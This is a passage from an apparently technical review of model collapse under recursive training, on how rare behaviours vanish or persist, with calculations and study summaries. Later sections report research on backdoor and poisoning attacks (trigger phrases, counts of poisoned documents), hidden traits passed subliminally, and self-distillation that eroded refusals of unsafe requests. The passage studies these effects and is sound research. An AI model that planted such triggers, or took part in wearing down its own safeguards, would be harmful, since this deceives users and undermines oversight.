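The rule that only the number of real examples matters holds for a learner whose only error is random. A systematic error depends on the share instead. Suppose a sharpening learner gives a rare behaviour 10% less probability than its frequency in the training set, and a share s of that set is real. The behaviour then settles at

0.9s/(0.1 + 0.9s)

of its true frequency. If 10,000 real examples make up 10% of the training set, this is 47%. If the same 10,000 make up 1%, it is only 8%. Each synthetic copy has been through the biased learner at least once, so adding more of them makes the bias worse.

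*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* gives an exact version of this for image generators that stop removing noise slightly early, as they must for numerical stability. Even if the networks learn perfectly from unlimited data, their outputs settle at a mixture of increasingly blurred versions of the original data. The average number of rounds of blurring is one divided by the share of real data, so it is two if half the data are real and ten if a tenth are. In theory, stopping progressively closer to the end in later generations removes the build-up of blur.

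In Gilestro's experiments, real data reduced collapse in every network tested. The image autoencoder ended with one kind of digit when it had no real data, but kept all thirty kinds when about 10% of its training images were real. The plain copier needed about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the autoencoder's sharpening, though the comparison is rough because the two networks were held to different goals. The recurrent network kept getting closer to the true distribution as the share of real data rose across the whole range tested, whereas the copier's diversity levelled off once a few per cent of its data was real.

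Extra real images also protected the typical bags in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Increasing the real images per round from eight to 72 raised the average number of real typical bags in a training set from 0.8 to 7.2. However, the training set stayed the same size, so the share of real images rose along with their number.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied the number and proportion of real examples separately and found that the two interact. A suitable amount of synthetic data reduced the error on real test data when real data were scarce, but synthetic data increased it when real data were plentiful. Synthetic examples can therefore help or harm a model at the same proportion of real data, which neither the copying formula nor the simple bias calculation predicts.

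### The objection from strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the count rule. It proves for linear regression that if synthetic data make up any fixed share of the training set, even 1%, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error.

With plenty of data, regression on a mixture learns a weighted average of the real and synthetic relationships. Suppose y rises by 1 for each unit of x in the real data but by 1.2 in the synthetic data. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the fitted slope is about 1.002. The slope is wrong by the synthetic share times the mismatch, and the squared error therefore has a floor of roughly

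(synthetic share)² × (squared mismatch).

At 1% synthetic data, this is a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and at 50% it is a quarter. "Collapse" here means that the error never reaches zero, even if the remaining error is tiny.

Unlike Gilestro's measure, this one averages the error over all inputs rather than recording which items survive, and it assumes that the synthetic source has a fixed error rather than drifting at random around the truth. Both results can hold for the same behaviour. If a synthetic source that never produces the behaviour makes up 1% of the data, the behaviour keeps 99% of its true frequency, and adding more data in the same proportions does not close the gap. If the synthetic share is 99%, the behaviour falls to 1% of its true frequency, but a large enough training set still contains many real examples of it.

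Dohmatob and colleagues add that giving real examples extra weight removes the floor only if the weight of the synthetic data shrinks towards zero. Extra weight cannot supply a behaviour that the real batch lacks. Changing the order of training may work better. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same floor when a model trains on mixed data but proves that a two-stage procedure avoids it.

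Large language models do not always behave like the regression. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at large scale, in which drift has almost no time to build up. Mixing rephrased text with natural text did not make results worse, but textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns associated with collapse. The rephrased text started from human documents, so it probably differed less from natural text, and the theory predicts a lower floor in that case.

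### Keeping the old data

In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that many studies had caused collapse by deleting all earlier data in each generation, and that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. Kazdan and colleagues tested this in three further settings. They fitted bell curves, fitted smooth densities to points on a plane, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. In all three, the error on real data rose steadily when new data replaced the old and stayed roughly stable when data accumulated. The language-model result may overstate this difference, because Liu and Han found shared random seeds in one of this group's pipelines.

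Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool. If all batches have n examples, the t-th batch makes up 1/t of the pool, so its sampling error adds about p(1 − p)/(t²n) to the variance of a behaviour's frequency, where p is that frequency. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. For a plain copier, the variance therefore stays below about 1.64 times that of the original real sample. Under replacement, it is about 100 times as large as in the original sample after 100 generations, if the behaviour is rare and n is large. With accumulation, a behaviour with ten expected copies in the original sample ends up with a typical error of 41% in its frequency, compared with 32% from the original sampling alone.

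The same series appears in a theorem by Kazdan and colleagues for a one-dimensional bell curve. When data accumulate, the expected variance shrinks to a fixed share of its original value, sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n), where n is the number of samples per generation. That share is 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100.

A behaviour in the original data can never disappear from the pool, but it can become much rarer. If ten of the original 10,000 examples show the behaviour and, by chance, no later batch adds any more, its share of the pool after 100 batches is a hundredth of what it was. Later batches do not restore a behaviour that the original sample missed.

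The pool grows with every generation, so training on all of it takes more compute each time. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random subset of constant size. In five settings, including language models trained from scratch on children's stories, the error rose faster than with the full pool but usually levelled off, whereas it kept rising when new data replaced the old. Rare behaviours are more likely to be lost under this scheme than the average error suggests. After 100 batches, a subset the size of one batch contains about 1% of the original examples. If a behaviour has ten original copies and no synthetic ones, there is about a 10% chance that the subset includes any of them. A given model will probably lack the behaviour, but a later one can learn it again because the examples stay in the pool.

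A bounded error can still be large. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline of models trained on their own outputs. They trained image generators on real photographs of faces together with images produced by earlier generations of the model. Quality and diversity kept falling over the few generations tested, though more slowly than without real data. Adding enough fresh real data in each generation prevented the decline.

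Turgeman and Tirer's theory may reconcile these findings. If a bell-curve model trains on an accumulating pool and receives no new real data, its error first rises and then levels off at no more than twice the error from the first real batch. In one of their examples, the total rise is 74%. A short experiment might therefore show only the rise. The image generators may also have had systematic errors, which the theory leaves out. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more practical test. It lowers the real share of the pool from 100% to 15% over six stages and counts the stages before performance drops below a chosen level.

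Retained data also preserve old mistakes. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, a fixed share of real data in every new batch eventually removes these mistakes, but perhaps very slowly. If a share α of each batch is synthetic, the synthetic examples reproduce the current error on average, and only the real ones move the estimate towards the truth. Batch t makes up 1/t of the pool, so it removes a fraction (1 − α)/t of the error. Over many batches, the error shrinks in proportion to t^−(1−α), and the squared error in proportion to t^−2(1−α).

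If more than half of each batch is synthetic, error falls more slowly as data is added than it would with real data alone. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. This calculation assumes that the developer cannot tell real examples from synthetic ones. In a pool of a million examples, of which 90% to 95% are synthetic, identifying the real ones and discarding the rest would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

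Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on small photographs. Later generations produced better images than the first whenever the new batches contained some real data, but the improvement shrank as the synthetic share grew. When the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

### Larger synthetic samples

A developer with no further real data can still slow the loss by drawing more synthetic examples in every generation. Xu and colleagues calculate the effect for the mean of a bell curve with a variance of one. If the first model trains on n real examples and generation t supplies nₜ synthetic ones, the squared error after T generations averages

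1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_(T−1).

The table gives this sum after 100 generations for four schedules. The last column applies the recursion for a plain copier, adapted to changing sample sizes, to a behaviour with ten expected copies in the original real sample.

| Synthetic sample in generation t | Final sample size | Squared error | Chance of losing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n | 100/n | 82% |
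| n × t | 99n | 6.2/n | 4% |
| n × t² | 9,801n | 2.6/n | 0.2% |
| n × 2ᵗ | 6 × 10²⁹ n | 2/n | 0.03% |

Linear growth in sample size fails the test of Xu and colleagues, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. But the sum grows so slowly that linear growth removes most of the risk for the first 100 generations, with far fewer samples than the schedules that satisfy the test. Doubling the sample every generation is practical for only a few generations.

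Extra synthetic samples do not bring back anything that is already lost, and they do not correct a learner's bias.

### A saved model as the target

A frozen copy of an early model is the closest equivalent in model training to a particle filter's recorded bearings, because its probabilities do not drift. Xie and Hu recommend keeping a frozen model trained on human data as an anchor, and a permanent core of human data.

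The simplest way to use a saved model is to generate part of every training set with it. Its outputs then take the place of the m real examples, and only the computing budget limits their number. Half a million outputs in each generation would keep a one-in-10,000 behaviour within about 10% of its frequency in the saved model. Generating more outputs would not correct any error in that frequency.

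But a developer who retrains a model usually wants it to change, for example to give better answers. The target should then combine the saved model with the new evidence, as a filter combines its prior with the bearings. If π₀(x) is the saved model's probability for text x, and r(x) is a reward, one such target is proportional to

π₀(x) × e^r(x).

Suppose the saved model shows a behaviour 1% of the time and e^r is half as large for that behaviour as for everything else. Its target frequency is about 0.5% in every generation because the reward counts only once. Repeated filtering would instead halve its odds each generation.

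At least three methods can move a later model towards such a target. To compare them, suppose the reward is the same for all texts and the behaviour's frequency has fallen from 1% to 0.01% in the current model.

An acceptance step uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with the current model proposing texts and the saved model defining the target. The rule always accepts a move to the behaviour, but only one in 10,000 proposals is such a move. The rule accepts a move away from the behaviour about 1% of the time. The behaviour's frequency therefore approaches 1%, but closing half the gap takes about 69 proposals per training example. If the current model never produces the behaviour, the step cannot restore it.

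Importance weighting gives each output a training weight equal to its probability under the saved model divided by its probability under the current one. Here each example of the behaviour gets a weight of about 100. The behaviour's weighted frequency is correct on average, but a sample of 10,000 outputs is expected to contain only about one example, and 37% of such samples contain none. The effective sample size, a common warning measure, is still about 5,000, so it gives little sign of the problem.

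Long texts are harder for both methods, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' token probabilities is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and is independent across tokens, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 2. The effective sample size is then about e⁻⁴, or 2%, of the number of texts.

*Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) tested a related method over repeated rounds of self-training. The method used weights to select generated examples that were closer to a set of valid ones, so its target came from retained data rather than a saved model. Accuracy still fell, but much more slowly than with a filter based on the model's own judgement.

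A divergence penalty adds a cost to training when the new model's probabilities differ from the saved model's. Its effect on rare behaviours depends on which model's outputs the developer averages over. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the current model's outputs:

sum over x of q(x) log(q(x)/π₀(x)),

where q is the current model. If a behaviour falls from 1% to one in a billion and everything else keeps its relative frequency, this penalty is only about 0.01. It stays there if the behaviour vanishes, because a text with zero probability contributes nothing. The current model's samples would almost never include the behaviour, so they would provide almost no signal to restore it.

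Averaging over the saved model's outputs instead gives

sum over x of π₀(x) log(π₀(x)/q(x)).

For the same fall, this penalty is about 0.15, and it becomes infinite if the behaviour's probability reaches zero. About one in every hundred samples from the saved model shows the behaviour, and these samples raise its probability in the current model. In practice, minimising this penalty means training on the saved model's outputs, which is the same as the simple method.

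No published study seems to have tested penalising divergence from a frozen model over several generations of recursive training. The closest evidence is Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems. Penalising departures from the starting model on problems it had failed turned a large loss of coverage into a small gain. However, the experiment used a program to check answers and did not retrain successive models on unfiltered outputs.

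Gilestro tested a saved model differently, by averaging its weights with those of its descendants. Three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. When each model merged with its own ancestor from three generations earlier, average accuracy on all six skills ended at 66%, compared with 27% when it merged with a model from another line. Models that never merged reached 80%, so even merging with an ancestor lowered accuracy. The models trained on real examples of both new and old skills, so the experiment did not test whether an ancestor can restore behaviours lost to drift.

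A saved model can restore only the behaviours it contains. A rare behaviour may have been missing from its training data, a sharpening learner may have made it rarer still, or the model may have been saved after the behaviour was lost. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population adopted its own collapsed output as the reference for later generations and never recovered the items it had lost. Comparing later models with such a reference would not reveal the loss, because the later models would match it. The developer would need real data from outside the loop to detect the missing behaviours.

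## Why a behaviour is not a particle

A particle is either in the set or gone, whereas a behaviour is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of prompt. A network can have that tendency without showing it in any output that a developer collects. The copying formulas apply to a behaviour only if each new model learns it solely from countable examples. Real networks break this condition, since some behaviours survive without any examples and others fail to take hold despite hundreds.

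### Exposure

Call the kind of prompt that brings out a behaviour its trigger. The behaviour's exposure is the chance that a random training sample shows it:

exposure = P(trigger) × P(behaviour given the trigger).

Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in 1,000, and the model shows the behaviour in 1% of its responses to it. The chance that a sample contains the behaviour (its exposure) is then one in 100,000. A round of 100,000 samples contains one example of the behaviour on average, and 37% of rounds contain none.

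A behaviour that always follows its trigger has the same exposure if the trigger occurs in only one prompt in 100,000. But a round with no copies of the behaviour affects the next model differently in the two cases. If the trigger is common and the response rare, the next model still trains on about 100 counterexamples, in which a trigger prompt gets an ordinary response. If the trigger is rare, the round contains no trigger prompts, so the next model's response to one depends entirely on how it generalises.

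The developer's choice of prompts sets the first factor. If all 100,000 samples answered trigger prompts, about 1,000 would show the 1% behaviour. If a developer retrains a model only on its own answers to mathematics problems, refusals of dangerous requests have an exposure close to zero, however reliably the model refuses.

Backdoors give a single-generation test of the formula. A backdoor is a response that someone has trained a model to give only when a trigger is present. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors and trained a clean "student" model to imitate each of these "teachers", a process called distillation. The trigger words appeared in about 1% of the distillation prompts or in none. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers between 10% and 93% of the time, while no student did so more than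 6% of the time.

A student model can train on the words its teacher sampled or on the teacher's probabilities for every possible word. Using the probabilities is like passing on a particle filter's weights without resampling. A response with a 1% probability then contributes to the training data at every trigger prompt instead of at about one in a hundred. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. Their teachers refused at least 99% of prompts containing a trigger, but no student saw an example of a triggered refusal. Students trained on sampled text refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, about the same as before training. Students trained on the full probabilities for ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%.

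Broad knowledge passed through both channels. A small student model trained only on number sequences scored 56% on a science test if its teacher had been trained on that test's training questions, and 47% if not. Such knowledge probably changes a teacher's outputs on many prompts, whereas a backdoor changes them on only a few. A steady average score is therefore poor evidence that a conditional behaviour has survived.

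### Inheritance through text and through weights

Writers on recursive training often treat two different loops as one. The developer can either train every successor from fresh or original weights or keep training the same weights.

| Starting weights | What the successor inherits | A behaviour missing from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Random | What the training data convey | Returns only through generalisation |
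| The original pretrained model | The same, plus that model's abilities | Can return if the original model had it |
| The previous model | The same, plus whatever its predecessor's weights hold | Can persist until later updates disturb it |

A particle filter resembles only the loop with random starting weights, because a deleted particle leaves nothing behind.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) shows how much a model's starting point can matter. A small network that learned to spell from scratch in every generation was a far worse copier than one that samples whole words, because it misspelled most rare words in its first generation. A pretrained language model's lineage kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations of training only on its own output, although the copying formula predicted 33%. The paper concludes that something outside the training text resupplied them,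 and pretraining is the obvious candidate. When 30% of each generation's text was fresh human writing, the formula predicted the surviving share to within one percentage point.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran both loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a general tendency towards harmful advice, and trained successors on the models' outputs. When every successor started from the original model, which lacked the trait, the trait usually held steady or faded. Of 270 such runs on generated documents, only 12 showed the trait growing by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale.

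They also used preference training, in which each round made the latest model's answers more probable and the original model's less probable. Traits grew reliably when they kept training the same weights, in some runs to an extreme, but the growth mostly vanished when they restarted each round from the original weights. Both versions applied the same kind of selection, so the difference came from what carried over between rounds. The training penalty may explain part of this difference, because it held each model near its own starting point, which moved with the trait only when training continued on the same weights.

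When training continues from the same weights, a behaviour can last a long time without appearing in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The switching declined only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on data without the trigger. A system that only copied examples would have lost the behaviour in the first round that contained none.

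But retraining can weaken behaviours that the developer did not try to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a model trained on problems it had written and solved. Its rate of safe responses fell to 63.5% after reinforcement learning, and to 52.25% when the researchers instead fine-tuned the initial model on only the correct solutions. The researchers doubt that bad training data caused the decline.

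### A capability that outputs do not reveal

Unlearning is training that suppresses an unwanted capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to separate a model's behaviour from the capabilities its weights still hold. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained two student models to match the oracle's token probabilities. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

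Both students learned to behave almost exactly like the oracle. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

An oracle is rarely available in practice, so Lee and colleagues also applied three standard unlearning methods and distilled the resulting models into random networks. The new networks relearned the suppressed skills more slowly than their teachers in every case, though one method gave weak results in arithmetic. Finally, they tried a partial reset:

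new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

Training continues on the same weights when α = 0 and starts afresh when α = β = 1. A larger α made the suppressed skill harder to recover, but restoring the wanted skills also took more computation.

Drift cannot explain why the fresh students lacked Korean, because they trained on full probabilities rather than a small sample of text. The hidden capability had little effect on the outputs they imitated. However, Lee and colleagues suppressed it deliberately, and they did not test whether a behaviour that disappears through repeated sampling also stays hidden in weights carried over from one generation to the next.

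### Traits that pass without examples

Text can also carry a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard every output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than it did before fine-tuning.

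The effect seems to need a shared starting point, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts change with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The component of this step along δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which is never negative. Small steps on any prompts therefore move the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, perpendicular to δ. The argument fails if the two models started from unrelated weights.

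In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) took a teacher that was good at counting letters and trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model as the teacher improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, no better than before, although direct training on the task raised that model to 80.9%.

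They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The training data contained neither names nor French, so exposure was zero and the copying formula predicts no transfer. Sampling still made transfer much harder. A student that saw only the numbers the teacher had picked, not its probabilities, needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French.

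Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standing instructions used in its training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

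Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and used these as the first teachers. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, while generation one mentioned them in 56% of answers and generation ten in 21%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three lineages because most of their outputs passed the numbers-only filter, so the average lineage may lose the trait sooner.

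They also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. In generation ten the shift was still about 58% of the teacher's. When they removed the standing instructions, the shift remained positive on every prompt, although none of 180 answers mentioned an owl. A developer who only counted outputs without the instructions would have recorded the trait as extinct. When they added a generation-ten model's own shift to the original model at the strongest setting, also without the instructions, owls appeared in 19% of answers on average across the three lineages.

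Behaviours can also reach a model by routes that bypass the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs but acquired a hidden trait of the model that scored them. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that an influence with no visible effect on outputs can remain in the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past gradients, and that later training can release it. Resetting the weights but keeping these averages would leave this route open.

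### How many examples install a behaviour

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text and the documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

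Gilestro takes this as another case of the rule that the number of real examples matters and their share does not. The share may not have mattered here because the clean documents did not contain the trigger, so they did not change how often gibberish followed it. After seeing one document with the trigger followed by gibberish, a copier that kept separate frequencies for each context would produce gibberish after the trigger every time, however much other text it saw. The networks needed more than 100 such documents, so Gilestro's minimum of one expected copy per generation may be far too few for a network trained from scratch.

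Such a threshold would greatly speed up the loss of behaviours. Suppose a behaviour has 300 expected copies per round, and a fresh model needs 250 to learn it. Drift changes the count by about 17 per round, so half the lineages would fall below 250 within roughly 30 rounds. A plain copier, which has no threshold, would take about 870 rounds to lose the behaviour in half its lineages. Real thresholds are probably less sharp, which would weaken the effect.

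The figure of 250 documents does not always hold either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents. With 250 documents, models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never showed the behaviour. With 50,000 documents, after fine-tuning, the larger model showed it at least once in 32 attempts on about 30% of tasks, and the smaller model did so on 1.5%.

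In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 1,500 planted examples, the peak rate of this behaviour stayed between 42% and 62% even among 400,000 clean ones. Training on 5,000 planted examples alone gave 0%, so the clean data evidently helped install the behaviour. A rule based only on the number or share of planted examples would not predict this.

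Whether a given number of copies is enough can also depend on the other examples in the training set. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended in a short trigger string and were answered with a refusal. With the same 150 refusals, a small Qwen student refused about 10% of triggered prompts when people had written the other 2,850 answers, and 62% when its teacher had written them. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues suggest that the teacher's style was easier to learn, which left more capacity for the rare examples.

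A copied particle is identical to its parent, but this behaviour became much more specific in a single generation. Llama teachers refused every prompt that ended with the right string, but also 71% of those that ended with a wrong one. Their students refused 97% of prompts with the right string and 6% of those with a wrong one.

### Behaviours that survive or vanish together

Suppose 20 behaviours each have one expected copy per round. If a model stored them separately, almost every round would be missing at least one, but the chance of a round missing all 20 would be about two in a billion. If instead all 20 depend on one internal feature, such as a general habit of caution, and an example of any of them maintains it, then the feature has 20 expected copies per round. The behaviours tend to survive together, but an update that damages the feature can remove them all at once.

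*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits form clusters, so a teacher model with one trait can bring out a different trait in its student.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained two 14-billion-parameter models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests. At first, the models refused or answered safely every time. In each round, the same model served as teacher and student, and the teacher also saw a harmless cue such as "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in the other.

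Those figures come from the highest-scoring round, but the direction of the effect was clear. Cues from a simulated user that praised refusals also raised compliance, while an instruction not to help did not. A process that only copied its starting answers could not have produced unsafe answers from safe ones. One possible explanation is that the updates weakened a feature that many refusals depend on. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the effect, so it was not inevitable.

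Drift removes good and bad behaviours alike. De Muri and colleagues' fresh student models mostly did not inherit harmful backdoors, but the same process could remove a model's warning about a rare drug interaction, or its refusal of a dangerous request that few people make. A developer can make a known safeguard appear more often in the training data by adding prompts that trigger it to every round. If training continues on the same weights, the absence of an unwanted behaviour from the outputs is weak evidence that it has been removed.

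### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have followed a behaviour with an exposure near one in 100,000 through repeated self-training of a large language model. Roe and colleagues and Vo and colleagues gave their first models strong traits, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models initially complied with more than a quarter of unsafe requests. The backdoor experiments used rare triggers, but most covered only one generation.

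Researchers could test this directly by planting several behaviours with known triggers and response rates in one model. They would then train successors on the same sampled text, starting some from random weights, some from the original model's weights and others from the previous model's weights. Some of the behaviours should have equal exposure but different combinations of trigger frequency and response rate. If those behaviours disappeared at different speeds, exposure alone would not be enough to predict their loss.

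## Forecasting which rare behaviours will be lost

Suppose a developer plans to retrain a model on its own outputs for 20 generations and wants to know whether a behaviour that appears once in a thousand outputs will survive. The formulas for drift, selection and real data combine into one calculation. Let n be the number of synthetic outputs in each training set, m the number of fresh real examples, and k the rate at which the developer's filter keeps the behaviour, relative to everything else. Each copy in one training set then leaves an average of

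s = kn/(n + m)

copies in the next, and the real data add another mp. Working backwards, as in the recursion of Suresh and colleagues, gives

The probability that a rare behaviour is absent from training set t is approximately exp(−knp gₜ − mp(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ)), where g₁ = 1 and gⱼ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−s gⱼ).

With no filter and no real data, this formula reduces to the earlier one for a plain copier. With real data, a behaviour that is absent from one training set may return in the next. The table applies the formula to p = 0.1%, n = 10,000 and t = 20.

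| Training loop | Chance that the behaviour is absent |
|---|---|
| No filter, no real data | 40% |
| Filter keeps the behaviour 10% less often | 79% |
| 1,000 real examples added per generation | 1.5% |
| Outputs equivalent to only 1,000 independent draws | 91% |

These figures depend on the accuracy of the inputs and on an assumption behind each one. If the developer estimated p from ten cases in 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the 40% in the first row could be anything from 19% to 64%.

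| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting frequency, p | The prompts stay the same, and a grader can recognise the behaviour |
| Synthetic sample, n | The outputs are independent draws from the model |
| Real-data budget, m | The real examples show the behaviour at its original frequency |
| Relative keep rate, k | The rate is the same in every generation |
| Generations, t | Each successor learns the behaviour only from its training set, not from inherited weights |

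The developer can estimate the chance that every behaviour on a list survives by multiplying their individual chances, as Benati and colleagues do. If 20 behaviours each have a 60% chance of surviving, the chance that all survive is about one in 27,000. Multiplying is wrong for behaviours that depend on a shared feature of the network, because their survival is not independent.

The calculation also assumes that the learner reproduces the frequencies in its training set. A developer can test this assumption without running all 20 generations.

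### Measuring a loop's effective size

Population geneticists have a similar problem, because a wild population usually drifts faster than its head count implies. They estimate an effective population size from how much gene frequencies change between samples. A developer can do the same by training many successors of one model, each on its own fresh sample, and measuring how often each successor shows the behaviour. Under drift,

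effective size = p(1 − p) ÷ (variance between successors − measurement noise).

This describes the loop as a whole, including the training, whereas the effective sample size of a particle filter describes only its weights.

With 10,000 samples and p = 1%, the successors' frequencies should have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. If the developer observes 0.315 points after removing measurement noise, the variance is about ten times the expected value and the effective size is about 1,000.

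The developer sees only some of each successor's outputs, so the measurements are noisy. Testing M outputs adds about p(1 − p)/M to the variance. If the developer tests 10,000 outputs per successor and doesn't subtract this added variance, a loop with an effective size of 10,000 appears to have an effective size of about 5,000.

Some measurements involve two sampling steps, each of which adds noise. Jónás, Taus and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Effective Population Size from Temporal Allele Frequency Changes*, studied experiments in which biologists sample fruit flies, pool their DNA and then read random fragments from the pool. In simulations, estimators that corrected for only one of the two steps were often badly biased. A test that draws prompts at random and then collects several answers to each also has two sampling steps.

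Even after the noise is subtracted, the estimate can be unreliable if there was too much of it. Lynch and Ho (2020), in *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data*, warn that small samples from a large population can produce nonsensical or even negative estimates. Suppose the true effective size is 10,000 and the developer trains 100 successors. With 1,000 test outputs per successor, the typical error in the estimated drift variance is about 1.6 times the variance itself. With 100,000, it is about 16% of the variance. It therefore makes sense to measure the effective size on a fairly common behaviour, though the result may not hold for rarer ones.

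The extra variance behind an effective size of 1,000 may arise because the outputs shared random numbers or because the training itself is erratic. Zhang and colleagues show that if two models trained on equally many rare examples can produce the rare behaviour at different frequencies, this variation adds to the sampling variance of the next training set. In the example above, training noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points would account for nearly all of the excess variance. Drawing ten times as many samples would then raise the effective size only from about 1,000 to 1,100. The developer can separate the two causes by training several successors on the same sample and changing only the training seed.

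### When the average also moves

The method assumes that the behaviour's average frequency stays at p. Suppose instead that the learner sharpens, so that the average frequency falls by a fifth each generation, from 1% to 0.8% in the first. If the developer measures how far each successor is from the parent's 1%, the measurement counts this shift as drift, and the effective size comes out near 2,000 instead of 10,000. If the developer measures the spread around the successors' own average, the estimate is 10,000 or more, which suggests that the behaviour has an even chance of lasting about 290 generations. But its expected count falls from 100 to below one after only 21 generations.

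The developer should therefore report the average and the variance separately. The forecast can include the average through k, which then covers the learner's bias as well as the filter's. Here k would be 0.8, but it may change as the behaviour becomes rarer, so it helps to measure k at more than one starting frequency.

Detecting small shifts takes many successors. If the standard deviation between successors is 0.1 percentage points, about 400 are needed to distinguish a fall from 1% to 0.99% from chance at two standard errors. Yet the same proportional fall in each of 100 generations would remove about 63% of the behaviour. A long chain can be more informative than many short ones. Lynch and Ho calculate that in large populations, where drift is weak, the variance of an estimated selection strength is inversely proportional to the cube of the number of generations sampled, but only to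 the first power of the number of individuals in each sample.

Population genetics also has a test for whether changes are purely random. Under drift, the change in one generation does not predict the change in a later one, so across many gene sites the two should be uncorrelated. The two intervals must not share a measurement, because sampling error would then affect both changes. If the developer overestimates a frequency in generation one by chance, the change into that generation looks too large and the change out of it too small, which creates a spurious negative correlation. For L independent sites, a standardised covariance beyond ±1.96/√L is evidence against pure drift. With 400 independent behaviours, the threshold would be about ±0.1. A failed test does not identify the cause, which could be selection, a biased learner or new data from outside.

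### A forecast built from single generations

Zhang and colleagues replace the assumption of plain copying with measurements of the learner. They forecast the chance that after six rounds a generator produces typical rare examples less than half as often as the original data did. Their method has five steps:

1. Run a few short chains at a small number of settings and save the models' outputs. For one learner they used six settings and 32 chains per setting.
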